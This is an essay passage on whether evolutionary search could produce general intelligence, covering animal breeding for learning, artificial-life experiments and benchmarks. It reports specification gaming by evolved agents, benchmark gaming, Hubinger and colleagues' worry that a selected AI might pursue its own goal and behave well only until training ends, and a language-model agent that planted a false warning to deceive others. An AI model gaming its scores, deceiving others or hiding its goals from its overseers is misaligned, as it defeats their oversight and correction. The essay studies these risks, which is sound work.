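A measure could identify general intelligence perfectly and still be useless to a search. Clune cites Stanley and Lehman's example of bacteria, which all score zero on an IQ test, so a search could not use the test to select among them.

An obvious remedy is a series of gradually harder tests, which Shulman and Bostrom suggest, citing earlier work by Legg. To see how much this could help, suppose a design needs ten improvements, and each one turns up in one mutant in a thousand. If only the finished design scores, all ten have to appear in the same mutant, which takes about 10^30 tries on average. If each improvement raises the score as soon as it appears, the search takes about 10,000 tries.

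Legg and Hutter's formula already contains the beginning of such a series, because even very stupid agents get different scores, and each of the following abilities raises the score. An agent that records which action has brought the best rewards will usually beat one that acts at random. If it also remembers its previous action, it can win the alternating game, and if it looks one more round ahead, it can learn to climb the slide.

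But this series may lead to a dead end. The agents improve by keeping statistics on longer and longer histories. If each round can go four ways, a table covering every possible history of 20 rounds has about 10^12 rows. Leike and Hutter prove that a large enough table, listing what AIXI would do in the early rounds, scores almost as high as AIXI. If a search kept adding rows, its scores would therefore rise while it moved towards a table too large to build instead of an agent that can generalise. This is deception in the sense introduced earlier. The programmer could penalise memory use, but she would have to anticipate the problem, and there may be others like it.

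Stanley and Lehman think such problems are typical of ambitious goals. In their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that the stepping stones to a great discovery rarely resemble the discovery. The first computers used vacuum tubes, but the inventors of vacuum tubes were not trying to build computers. Someone who had supported only inventions that looked like computers would have passed over vacuum tubes. Stanley and Lehman therefore prefer novelty search, which rewards behaviour unlike any seen before.

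The argument is convincing when the only available score measures resemblance to the final goal, as in the IQ example, but less convincing when a designer can reward useful abilities along the way. The intelligence of octopuses and crows suggests that a path of useful improvements leads at least from simple nervous systems to clever animals, and a series of tests for memory, learning and problem solving might follow a similar path. We have no similar evidence that such a path continues from clever animals to humans.

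### Benchmarks as targets

A programmer could select for success on a benchmark, a set of tasks that stands in for intelligence, but candidates can succeed at the tasks without being generally intelligent. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that scored about as well as people on standard IQ tests, according to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011). The programs could do little else, even though IQ tests may be a reasonable guide to general ability in people.

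The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which are based on Chollet's definition, are designed to be easy for people and hard to beat by memorisation or brute force. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. At first, the best AI score was about half a percent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had reached 62.7 percent by September 2026 on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9 percent on another harness, which used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. The foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

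So a near-perfect score on a test inspired by a definition of general intelligence does not settle whether a system is generally intelligent. The 37-point gap between the two harnesses also shows that the score depends on more than the model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. It also points out that Chollet's definition leaves open whether a system that never sets its own goals could meet the standard.

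Evolutionary search would exploit such gaps more thoroughly than a single round of testing would, because any trick that raises the score spreads through the population, including loopholes the programmer never noticed. Keeping the tasks secret helps only for a while, because each round of selection passes some information about them to the next generation, until the population has in effect trained on them. In MacKay's model, selection with recombination can pass on thousands of bits per generation.

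A search can make progress with an imperfect score even if people disagree about what counts as AGI, and people can then judge the winners on work the benchmark didn't cover. But once most candidates get nearly full marks, the benchmark no longer separates general problem solvers from specialists, and the programmer has to supply a harder one. If she has to do this repeatedly, whoever writes the tests is doing much of the work of finding general intelligence that the search was meant to do.

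### Selection without a score for intelligence

Natural selection did not test for intelligence directly. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues propose that intelligence and its abilities can arise from maximising a reward unrelated to intelligence. To avoid hunger, a squirrel needs eyesight to find nuts, memory to find them again, and some understanding of other squirrels to stop them stealing. Even a reward for collecting round pebbles might be enough in the real world, because a very good collector would need to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help, and perhaps set up a company. Silver and colleagues expect artificial agents to learn such abilities by trial and error, but they count reproductive success as one possible reward.

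Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). They argue that a single number represents competing objectives poorly, and that animals have separate drives, such as hunger and fear, whose importance changes with circumstances. They also think a powerful agent that maximises one number is too dangerous, because it may sacrifice anything the number leaves out. That danger is a good reason to be careful about what the number measures. But competing drives are a weak objection to evolving intelligence, because natural selection in effect compared organisms by one quantity, how well they passed on their genes, and still produced animals with many drives.

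Both sides can agree that whether selection produces intelligence depends heavily on the environment. In a field containing only pebbles, a machine that walks up and down in straight lines collects them all, so no amount of selection for collecting pebbles would make it cleverer. A rich environment doesn't guarantee general intelligence either. The world that produced humans also produced horseshoe crabs and millions of other species without general intelligence, all under selection for reproduction.

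In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment determines when the agent gets its rewards, so specifying the environment also specifies the goal. Legg and Veness reach a similar conclusion when they consider more complex reference machines. They think the best one would closely resemble the real world, with each challenge coming up about as often as it does in reality, which would make the intelligence measure a simulation of the world.

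Designing a world instead of a score can still make the problem easier. The programmer needs only a supply of problems that intelligence helps to solve, whereas writing a good series of tests requires some idea of what progress towards intelligence looks like at each stage. The inhabitants can provide some of these problems themselves, because each is part of the others' environment. Clune hopes to automate the rest by having an algorithm generate the environments. The programmer has less control this way, since the population may survive just as well through armour or rapid breeding as through thinking. She then has to change the world until thinking gives an advantage, which requires some way to tell whether it does.

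### Scores and goals

Even a perfect measure of intelligence would not determine the winning system's goals. Selection acts on what candidates do in the tests, and different goals can produce the same behaviour there. Suppose every test maze has a green lamp beside its exit. An agent that looks for exits and an agent that looks for green lamps will get the same score, so selection can't favour either. Their behaviour would differ only in a maze where the lamp is somewhere else.

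In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use human evolution to illustrate how selection can produce a system whose goals differ from what it was selected for. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, follow rules that worked in the past. Humans also make plans to get what they want, but few want to increase the frequency of their genes. For most of human history, wanting food, sex and company served reproduction well enough, but people now use contraception, and many choose to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues worry that machine learning could likewise produce a system that pursues a goal of its own, and that if the system understood its situation, it might behave well only until training ended.

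Quintin Pope objects to this use of evolution in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution shaped human minds only indirectly, by selecting genomes, which influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Each person then acquired most of their knowledge and values by learning. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a network's connections directly. Pope therefore thinks that training an AI model is more like a person's learning within one lifetime, and that the mismatch between evolution and human values is poor evidence about such models.

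Pope's objection is a good reason not to treat human evolution as a forecast for gradient descent, although the green lamp example applies to any training method that judges only behaviour. The comparison with humans is much closer when evolution searches over learners, because the outer search selects designs by their results and each system then forms its own goals as it learns, as people do. The comparison is weaker if selection sets the weights directly and the network learns nothing afterwards, because selection then acts on the same network that it tests.

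Evolutionary search could still produce intelligence despite this. Humans became intelligent without adopting the goal of spreading their genes. But a programmer who bred a generally intelligent system could not assume that it cared about its fitness score.

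## Breeding animals for learning ability

Since the 1920s, biologists have given animals a learning test, bred those that did best, and repeated the process with the offspring. These experiments start with existing brains in the physical world, so they test only one part of the problem, namely what improves when selection acts on a learning score.

### Tryon's rats

According to *Tolman and Tryon* (Innis, 1992), the psychologist Edward Tolman published the first study of selective breeding for maze learning. Tolman (1924) tested 82 white rats and set out to breed a "bright" strain and a "dull" one. He scored the rats on a rough combination of errors, running time and perfect runs. The two strains differed significantly in both generations he bred, but Wahlsten (1972) recounts that he abandoned the project because the maze test was so unreliable. A rat that scored well once was hardly more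 likely than any other to score well again.

His student Robert Tryon began again in 1927 with a better test, described in *The Genetics of Behavior* (Hall, 1951). Each rat ran 19 times through a maze with 17 blind alleys, and its score was the number of times it entered a blind alley. A machine delivered the rats into the maze so that nobody handled them, and an electric recorder counted the errors. Starting from 142 rats of mixed stock, Tryon mated the brightest rats from the brightest litters with each other, and did the same with the dullest. After about seven generations, the scores of the two lines hardly overlapped. He continued for 18 generations, but selection had negligible effects after about the seventh. W. T. Heron repeated the experiment at the University of Minnesota with similar results, and his lines had reached their sixteenth generation by the time he published *The Inheritance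 of Brightness and Dullness in Maze Learning Ability* (Heron, 1941).

Some psychologists have suspected that such differences come from the experimenters' expectations. In 1963 Rosenthal and Fode told students that ordinary rats were maze-bright or maze-dull, and the supposedly bright ones did slightly better. *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, a review of this literature, convincingly replies that this effect was far smaller than the difference Tryon bred, and that his automatic maze left students no chance to influence the rats during a test. Expectations also do not easily explain why the gap grew over several generations and then stopped growing.

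Tryon had also solved Tolman's problem of unreliable scores. *Individual Differences* (Tryon, 1942) reports a reliability of 0.99 for a 17-alley maze, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent differences between rats. Rats largely kept their ranking when they relearned the maze six to eight months later, a gap of more than a third of a rat's lifespan. Tryon considered the scores as consistent as those from human intelligence tests.

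A consistent score can still measure something narrow. Tryon warned against calling performance in one maze "maze ability", because the name implies a general capacity to learn all kinds of mazes. He preferred to define the behaviour as the number of errors in a particular maze under particular conditions.

### What the bright rats were better at

In 1949, L. V. Searle compared the two lines on a range of other measures and found that the bright rats were not better on all of them. The lines differed in motivation and in specific traits. Motivation matters because a rat that cares more about food has more reason to learn a maze with food at the end.

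An earlier experiment by Krechevsky, which Hall describes, suggests another difference. Krechevsky gave rats from Tryon's seventh generation a problem with no solution, in which the correct path through a box changed at random from trial to trial. Rats in this situation try simple rules, such as following a visual cue or taking a particular direction. The bright rats mostly tried spatial rules, the dull rats mostly tried visual ones, and unselected rats tried both about equally. Spatial rules probably help in a maze of left and right turns. Selection may therefore have produced rats that started with the right kind of guess for Tryon's maze, which would be a handicap in a task that depended on visual cues.

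The lines also differed in temperament. Tryon reported that the bright rats were more easily upset outside the maze, while the dull rats were more upset inside it. Fear of the maze may therefore have caused some of the dull line's errors.

Hall found a similar side effect when he bred rats for fearfulness, which he measured by how often they defecated or urinated in a strange enclosure. He had never selected for aggression, but when he and a colleague later put rats together in pairs, fifteen rats from the fearless line started 326 attacks and fifteen from the fearful line started 68.

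### Flies that became better climbers

In an experiment published in 2002, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for learning ability. The flies had to learn which of two surfaces had been paired with a bitter substance, and then avoid laying eggs on it. Learning speed and memory improved. But Mery and Kawecki also found that larvae from the improved lines did worse in competition with other larvae.

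In *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* (2025), Hamlin, Baumann and colleagues starved flies for most of a day, exposed them to one odour without food, and then to another odour with sugar. The flies then had 30 minutes to climb out of a starting chamber into one of two arms, each with one of the odours. Those that chose the odour paired with sugar took the test again four hours later, and only those that chose it both times could breed. After ten generations, the selected flies were no better than the controls at choosing the right odour, but they were much more likely to leave the starting chamber in the first test.

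| Measure | Heritability | Selected flies, generation 10 | Control flies, generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the sugar odour, first test | 0.069 | 52% | 51% |
| Chose the sugar odour, four hours later | 0.103 | 54% | 59% |
| Left the starting chamber, first test | 0.61 | 75% | 52% |
| Left the starting chamber, four hours later | 0.305 | 72% | 71% |

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Animal breeders use it to predict how a trait will respond to selection:

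response per generation = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation. If the parents were equally exceptional in both traits, the first-test heritabilities would predict about nine times as much progress in climbing as in learning. (This is only a rough guide, because Hamlin and colleagues' figures include some genetic effects that parents do not reliably pass on.)

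The odour choice was also a poor test of which flies had learned. Only about half of them chose correctly, as they would by guessing, and a fly that guessed in both tests had a one in four chance of being right both times. Many of the parents must therefore have been lucky. By contrast, a fly that stayed in the starting chamber always failed, however well it had learned. The difference in climbing was still present in descendants of the selected flies up to 36 generations after selection ended.

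Hamlin and colleagues suggest that training the flies several times before each test might strengthen selection on learning, and they acknowledge that ten generations may be too few for traits with such low heritability. But *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* reports that ten generations were enough in parasitic wasps. Female wasps laid eggs on a yellow or blue background, and a day later they entered a tube with one yellow end and one blue end. Only those that went to the colour they had been trained on could breed. Learning improved significantly in all four selected lines and showed no consistent change in the four control lines.

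Breeding animals for high scores on a learning test can produce better learners. Whether it does depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from heritable differences in learning, and how much comes from luck or from a trait that is easier to change by breeding, such as climbing ability. A programmer breeding simulated animals would face the same problem if the animals had to move well before they could show what they had learned.

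### Selecting for larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues selected guppies for brain size relative to body size, without using learning tests. Weighing a guppy's brain means killing the fish, so each pair first produced at least two clutches of young. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes how the researchers then compared each parent's brain weight with the weight expected for a fish of that length, added the two parents' results, and bred from the offspring of the highest- and lowest-scoring pairs. They did this in three separate populations, each starting with 75 pairs.

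After just two generations of selection, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9 percent in relative brain size, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* reports that by the fifth generation they differed by 15.4 percent in relative brain size and 11.9 percent in number of neurons. These figures compare lines bred in opposite directions, so they overstate how much the large-brained fish differed from ordinary guppies.

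The large-brained fish did better on some learning tests. Large-brained females outperformed small-brained females in one task. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster than small-brained males. But in the study of serial reversal learning, in which the rewarded choice keeps switching, brain size did not predict the learning strategies of 96 females from the seventh generation.

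The biologists Healy and Rowe disputed the conclusion that larger brains had made the females better learners, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. The results are hard to interpret partly because selection for larger brains changed other traits too. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) found in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* that it also produced a more "proactive" personality. A bolder fish may explore a maze sooner and find the reward earlier without being a better learner. Large-brained males also had more developed sexual traits, which might affect how eagerly they search for a female.

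But the large-brained guppies had smaller guts and lower fertility, which fits the general finding that brains compete for energy with other tissues that need a lot of it. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that larger brains helped only females survive when predators were present.

The guppy results suggest that selecting for size as a substitute for ability is risky in evolutionary search. Brain size is easy to measure and responds well to selection, and a larger brain probably improves some kinds of learning. But a programmer who selected networks for their number of units would be even less sure of getting better learners than someone breeding guppies for brain size. A guppy with a useless larger brain would have trouble surviving long enough to breed, while a network with useless extra units could be selected in every round.

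### Whether there is a general ability to select

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the variation shared across tests the general factor, or *g*. If animals have a heritable general factor, breeding those that do well on one test should also improve their descendants' performance on others. Without one, selection might improve only the skill being tested.

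The size of this effect depends on the genetic correlation between the tests, the degree to which the same genes affect both. If two tests are equally heritable and have a genetic correlation of 0.3, selection that raises the first score by two standard deviations should raise the second by 0.6 standard deviations. If the correlation is zero, the second score should not change.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik concluded in a 2017 review that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence in those animals, but said researchers still had to establish whether the statistical factor represented general intelligence. Animals might do well on several tests because they are hungry, calm or active, and any of these traits could produce a general factor without a general ability to learn. Tryon's rats make this more plausible, since his lines differed in both motivation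 and fear. *Tryon's Rat Experiment* concludes that the rats' gains were mostly specific to mazes and did not reflect *g*.

If a general ability exists, a breeder can select for it more effectively by using many different tests. Suppose that 30 percent of the heritable variation in each test comes from general ability and 70 percent is specific to that test. General ability then accounts for only 30 percent of the genetic progress in the score when the breeder selects on one test, but about 81 percent when she selects on the average of ten, because the specific parts mostly cancel out.

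Averaging would also favour any other trait that helps on all the tests. If all ten tests used food as the reward, the breeder would select for appetite along with general ability. She could vary the reward, since rats will also learn a maze to escape from water, and male guppies will learn one to reach a female. But every test requires an animal to tolerate captivity and the equipment. A programmer can remove some of these differences by giving all candidates the same body and the same supply of energy, but selection would still favour candidates suited to any quirk that all the programmed tests share.

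If there were no general factor, selection could still improve many separate abilities, provided that each had its own test. The resulting animal would be good at the tested abilities, but there would be no reason to expect it to handle new kinds of problems, which general intelligence requires.

### Few generations and ready-made brains

Tryon's 18 generations are very few by evolutionary standards. At 25 years per generation, about 240,000 generations have passed since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. Breeding experiments also use small populations, so they mostly rearrange genetic differences that were already present. According to the guppy study of *Angiopoietin-1*, the rapid response in all three populations suggests that their brain-size differences came from such existing variation.

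Rearranging existing gene variants can take a trait well beyond its starting average but, as in the eight-bit example, the gains stop unless mutation supplies new variants. This may be why Tryon's lines stopped diverging after about seven generations. A longer experiment with a much larger population might get past such a limit, so Tryon's plateau does not show how far selection for learning could go.

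Every animal in these experiments inherited a brain that could learn, so the experiments are closer to evolution over learners than to selection alone. They provide no evidence about how hard it would be to evolve learning from a simple start.

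## Evolution experiments in simulated worlds

A simulated organism can start with no ability except copying itself, whereas the animals that breeders work with already have brains that learn. A computer can also run its descendants through thousands of generations, while breeders have to wait for their animals to grow up. Researchers can repeat the same experiment fifty times, or change one rule to see whether the outcome depended on it.

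### Rewards for intermediate steps

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida, a simulated world whose organisms are short computer programs. An organism copies its own instructions one by one, with occasional mistakes, and the copy usually replaces an organism in a neighbouring cell. Organisms that run faster leave more copies. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 15 that did the copying and 35 that did nothing. Each population held 3,600 organisms and ran for about as long as the ancestor would take to go through 16,000 generations.

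Organisms could speed up by performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The hardest was EQU, short for "equals", which compares two strings and outputs a one wherever they match. For example, comparing 1100 with 1010 gives 1001. The only logic operation available as a single instruction was NAND, which outputs a zero where both strings have a one, and a one everywhere else. Building EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus instructions that move the strings around, and the shortest EQU program that Lenski and colleagues wrote by hand had 19 instructions.

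Performing a function multiplied an organism's energy supply, and so its speed, by a factor that ranged from 2 for the easiest functions to 32 for EQU. An organism that performed all eight simpler functions therefore got energy about a million times as fast as one of the same length that performed none. Lenski and colleagues then changed which functions earned a reward.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
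|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they tested an average of 21 million different genomes each, compared with 12 million when all nine functions were rewarded. But there are more than 10^70 possible genomes of 50 instructions, and without the smaller rewards, selection did not favor genomes containing the parts from which EQU could be built.

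No single intermediate step was essential. Lenski and colleagues tried all 36 ways of withholding the reward from one or two simpler functions, and EQU evolved at least once in every case. A programmer may therefore not need to reward exactly the right series of steps towards a complex ability, as long as she rewards enough of them.

Some of the mutations that led to EQU lowered fitness. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in full, EQU appeared after 111 mutated generations. The changes raised fitness in 45 of those generations, made no difference in 48 and lowered it in 18. The last change before EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genome, but the next mutation in their line produced EQU. When the researchers undid the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. The new organism needed 35 of its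 60 instructions to perform EQU, and 22 of those also served simpler functions.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding useful steps. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps, which is a good defence of the experiment as a test of Darwin's theory but less helpful to someone trying to evolve intelligence. The researchers knew what EQU was made of, so they could set each reward according to the number of NANDs a function needed. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for general intelligence. EQU is also a tiny function that a person can write in 19 instructions, yet evolution tested millions of genomes to find it.

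### Searching for novelty instead of progress

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) doubt that designers can reward the right steps towards an ambitious goal, because the designers would have to know those steps in advance. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that a score based on a goal provides less guidance the more ambitious the goal is. Lehman and Stanley therefore left the goal out of the score.

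In their best-known experiment, a neural network steers a simulated robot through a maze. The obvious score is how close the robot gets to the exit before its time runs out. But one dead end lies just below the exit, behind a wall, and the open route goes a long way round. Selecting for closeness to the exit then typically goes wrong as follows:

1. Most of the first robots get stuck near the start.
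2. A mutant wanders into the dead end. It stops closer to the exit than the others, so it leaves more offspring.
3. Its descendants go further in until they reach the wall next to the exit.
4. To get out, a robot would have to turn back, which lowers its score. Selection removes the mutants that do so.

The maze is thus a case of deception, in which rising scores lead away from the solution. Novelty search instead gives a high score to a robot that stops somewhere new. The program records where earlier robots stopped and finds the *k* recorded points nearest to the new robot's end point. *NOVELEAT* gives the formula for the novelty *ρ* of a robot *x*, where *μ*₁ to *μ*ₖ are those nearest points:

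*ρ*(*x*) = [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*ₖ)] / *k*

Suppose *k* is 2 and two robots stop at these distances, in any unit of length.

| Where the robot stops | Distance to the exit | Distances to the two nearest earlier end points | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dead end | 5 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| In a corridor no robot has reached before | 40 | 12 and 16 | 14 |

Selection for closeness to the exit would favour the first robot, and novelty search would favour the second. As more robots end up in the dead end, stopping there scores lower for novelty, so the population spreads into the rest of the maze until a robot reaches the exit. Novelty search solves this maze significantly more often than selection for closeness, and Lehman and Stanley report that it needs significantly fewer trials. In their experiments with a simulated two-legged robot, controllers evolved by novelty search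 made it walk significantly further than controllers selected with an objective.

Lehman and Stanley expect novelty search to produce increasing complexity, because there are only so many simple ways to behave. Once the search has found those, anything new has to be more complicated.

The problem is that there are vastly more complicated behaviours than simple ones, and most are worthless. If the maze is divided into a ten-by-ten grid, a robot can stop in only 100 squares, one of which is the exit. But if a behaviour takes 20 measurements to describe, each with ten possible values, there are 10^20 behaviours, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years. Lehman and Stanley's result did hold up when they described the robots' behaviour in more detail. However, *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty* reports that novelty search can do poorly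 in mazes without outer walls, where a robot can always find somewhere new by wandering further away. Rewarding both novelty and closeness to the exit worked better there than rewarding either alone.

Novelty search also depends on a human judgement about which differences matter. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they stopped, which makes sense when the goal is to reach a place. If they had compared robots by how often they turned left, the search could have kept finding new counts of left turns without any robot leaving the first corridor. For general intelligence, someone would have to decide which new behaviours are interesting, and that may be nearly as hard as scoring intelligence.

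### Letting people or models choose what is interesting

On the website Picbreeder, which ran from 2008 until about 2016, users evolved images by picking the ones they liked. The program bred variations of those images, and users could publish the results for others to develop further. Each image came from a small neural network that calculated a colour for every point from the point's position. The surviving data include 9,758 published images, many of them recognisable objects. One picture of a car descended from a face by way of an eye and a frog.

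Picbreeder's image of a car evolved from an image of a face, which someone aiming for a car would probably not have chosen. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) note in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* that evolution fails when a program takes a Picbreeder image as its target and scores candidates by their resemblance to it. This supports Stanley and Lehman's argument about stepping stones. But Earle and colleagues also note that gradient descent works well on the same task if the network's wiring is fixed beforehand. A target that misleads evolutionary selection can therefore still guide a method that gets more information from each trial.

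Earle and colleagues also rebuilt Picbreeder, replacing the users with a vision-language model, a trained AI model that takes in both images and text. In each session, the model chose parents from 15 images for 20 generations and then published one image. They ran 2,000 sessions per experiment and repeated each experiment six times. They measured how well the published images covered a list of 1,824 common objects, how varied the images looked, and how varied their subjects were according to written captions. Higher numbers are better.

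| Who chose the images | Coverage of common objects | Visual variety | Variety of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the original site | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| The model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The model with 1,000 different personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

The model produced recognisable objects more often than random choice did, but its images were hardly more varied, because it kept publishing slight variations of the same few shapes. Prompting it with a thousand personalities raised the variety to about the human level on these measures. But 10 to 20 percent of those images were busy patterns that nobody could interpret, and the caption measure counted them as variety. Earle and colleagues still find the human collection more evocative.

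Neither version of Picbreeder tests evolutionary search by itself, because people made the selections in the original and a model trained on human data made them in the new version.

### Loopholes in scores and survival rules

The noisy images scored well because the researchers' measure did not fully capture what they wanted. Evolutionary search is good at finding such gaps. When the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on how fast they moved, some grew tall and gained speed by falling over.

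One response is to replace the score with survival. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, put small neural networks in a row of cells. At every moment, each network had some chance of copying itself, with random changes, into an empty cell next to it. Networks that lived longer therefore left more copies. Schmidgall and Hays used existing video games and robot simulations, and chose only what counted as death.

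In the tennis-like game Pong, a network died if it let the ball past. Its opponent followed fixed rules, and the networks evolved to use a position from which the opponent always returned the ball to the same spot, so they could survive forever without moving. In Space Invaders, destroying the last alien ends the game and the network's life, so the networks evolved to shoot every alien except one and then dodge its fire.

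In a third test, a two-jointed robot arm gained energy whenever its tip touched a target. The arm evolved to spin rapidly while folding and stretching, so that it swept across every place the target could be. When Schmidgall and Hays made movement use up energy, the arm evolved to reach slowly and precisely instead.

A rule that determines which organisms die can have loopholes, just as a fitness score can, and the programmer may have to close them one by one. Natural evolution has no such loopholes, because no one intended organisms to survive in a particular way.

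Each population learned a single task in a simple world, so Schmidgall and Hays are generous in describing the evolved behaviour as intelligent and creative. Their easiest test also shows that evolution can stop once a population has solved the only problem in its world. A network had to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart and died when the pole fell. The first 200 networks lasted about 100 time steps on average. After about 300 networks, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its copies soon filled all 32 cells. Networks could copy themselves only into empty cells, and none died any more, so no new ones could appear.

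### Tierra and Polyworld

Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike systems in computers, have long tried to build simulated worlds that keep producing new problems. Schmidgall and Hays trace the idea to a game called Darwin, created at Bell Labs in 1961, in which programs competed to stop each other from running. The first world to attract wide attention was Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray wrote one self-copying program and let its descendants compete for memory and processor time. Tens of thousands of different programs evolved from that first one.

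Some of the programs were parasites that had lost the instructions for copying themselves and used a neighbour's instead. This made them shorter and quicker to copy. Other programs then evolved resistance to the parasites. Ray had not planned either development. Each new kind of program created problems and opportunities for the rest.

Larry Yaeger's Polyworld, from the early 1990s, was closer to a world of animals. Its creatures had simple eyesight and neural networks, and they could eat, mate and fight. They evolved to look for food and to respond to one another. Their networks also learned during their lifetimes, but Yaeger supplied the learning rule, so evolution was working with creatures that could already learn.

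These worlds produced surprises at first, but then the changes became repetitive or minor. Lehman and Stanley describe three ways an arms race between evolving opponents can fail. Both sides may settle for mediocre strategies, both may cycle through the same strategies without progress, or one side may get so far ahead that losing no longer helps the other improve. *TerraLingua* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the worlds, which offered organisms too little to build on. A Tierran program could use its neighbour's code, but it could not invent a tool or write anything down.

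Stronger competition would not necessarily help. Lehman and Stanley discuss a controversial view in biology that selection is not the main cause of complexity. On this view, random change makes some lineages more complex, and strong selection can hold them back by removing everything that departs from the best current design. If so, a programmer who makes survival harder in the hope of evolving intelligence might get less complexity.

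### How to measure open-ended evolution

Open-ended evolution produces new and more complex forms indefinitely. In the 1990s, Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues developed activity statistics to test whether evolution in a simulated world is open-ended. These statistics measure how long each gene, or each type of organism, persists in the population. Researchers also simulate a "shadow" population with the same numbers of births and deaths, in which chance alone decides which organisms reproduce. Genes that last much longer than any in the shadow population are probably useful. A world passes the test if it keeps accumulating useful new genes without limit.

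By a version of this measure, activity keeps growing in the fossil record but levelled off in most artificial worlds. Alastair Channon later reported that his own artificial world, Geb, passed this test. His result did not settle the matter, because a steady supply of useful new genes need not produce anything as complex as an animal.

There is also no agreed definition of what the test should detect. *TerraLingua* points out that most definitions require researchers to decide beforehand what to count, while an open-ended system may produce novelty that nobody anticipated. A biologist who had decided to count new body shapes would have missed the evolution of language. A broader measure of novelty can count too much. Television static, for example, forms a new picture at every moment, but later pictures don't build on earlier ones. *TerraLingua* therefore looks for three signs together: innovations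 that persist, long lines of innovations that build on earlier ones, and rising complexity.

No artificial world is generally agreed to match life on Earth by any such standard. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because life has had billions of years and an entire planet. A world that levels off after a few thousand generations might start changing again later, and researchers cannot wait long enough to rule that out.

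### Worlds populated by language models

*TerraLingua* reports a recent attempt to build a richer world. Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin placed 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, where they had to find food to stay alive. A trained language model made each agent's decisions. Agents lived for at most 100 time steps. They could send messages, take energy from each other, reproduce, and leave written notes that others could read, edit or destroy. The researchers ran each version five times, for up to 3,000 time steps per run.

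| Version | Average survival of the population, in time steps | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| The prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| The prompt gives no motivation | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Plentiful food and a longer memory | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents cannot see existing notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |

When the prompt encouraged creativity, the agents wrote many notes but neglected food and reproduction, and the population died out after about one lifespan. In the main version, the agents used notes to share food locations, divide up work and set rules. After an order to report to a "command hub", agents wrote manifestos for independence. The longest chain of notes building on earlier ones averaged 175 links, compared with 102 when food was plentiful. But even in the main version, only about 0.4 percent of the notes scored above low for novelty.

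The researchers conclude that their world supports open-ended cultural evolution, but the evidence is thin. The run lasted 3,000 time steps, or only 30 full lifespans, which is too short to tell whether the changes would have levelled off. Language models also judged how novel the notes were and which built on others. The notes could not change the physical world, so no agent could invent a better way to gather food except by telling others where to look.

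The experiment is even weaker evidence about evolving intelligence. Agents inherited only a few numbers describing their personality, such as how open or dominant they were, and the language model itself never changed. One agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south to keep its path there clear, but it had not evolved the ability to deceive, because the model could already read, plan and mislead before the experiment began.

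### Language models that copy themselves

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) used small language models as the organisms. Each is a neural network that has learned a single text, its genome, which is also a computer program. When the program runs, it builds a new network and trains it to reproduce the same text. Mutations occur because the network generates the text one character at a time, with some randomness, and occasionally makes mistakes.

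In the first version, every mutation that altered the program was fatal. One changed the name under which a new network had to save itself, so the computer could not find it. Yampolskiy identified this difficulty in evolving software. Hintze avoided it by adding 48 lines that adjusted settings such as the network's size and learning speed. A mistake in one of these lines would change a setting slightly instead of breaking the program.

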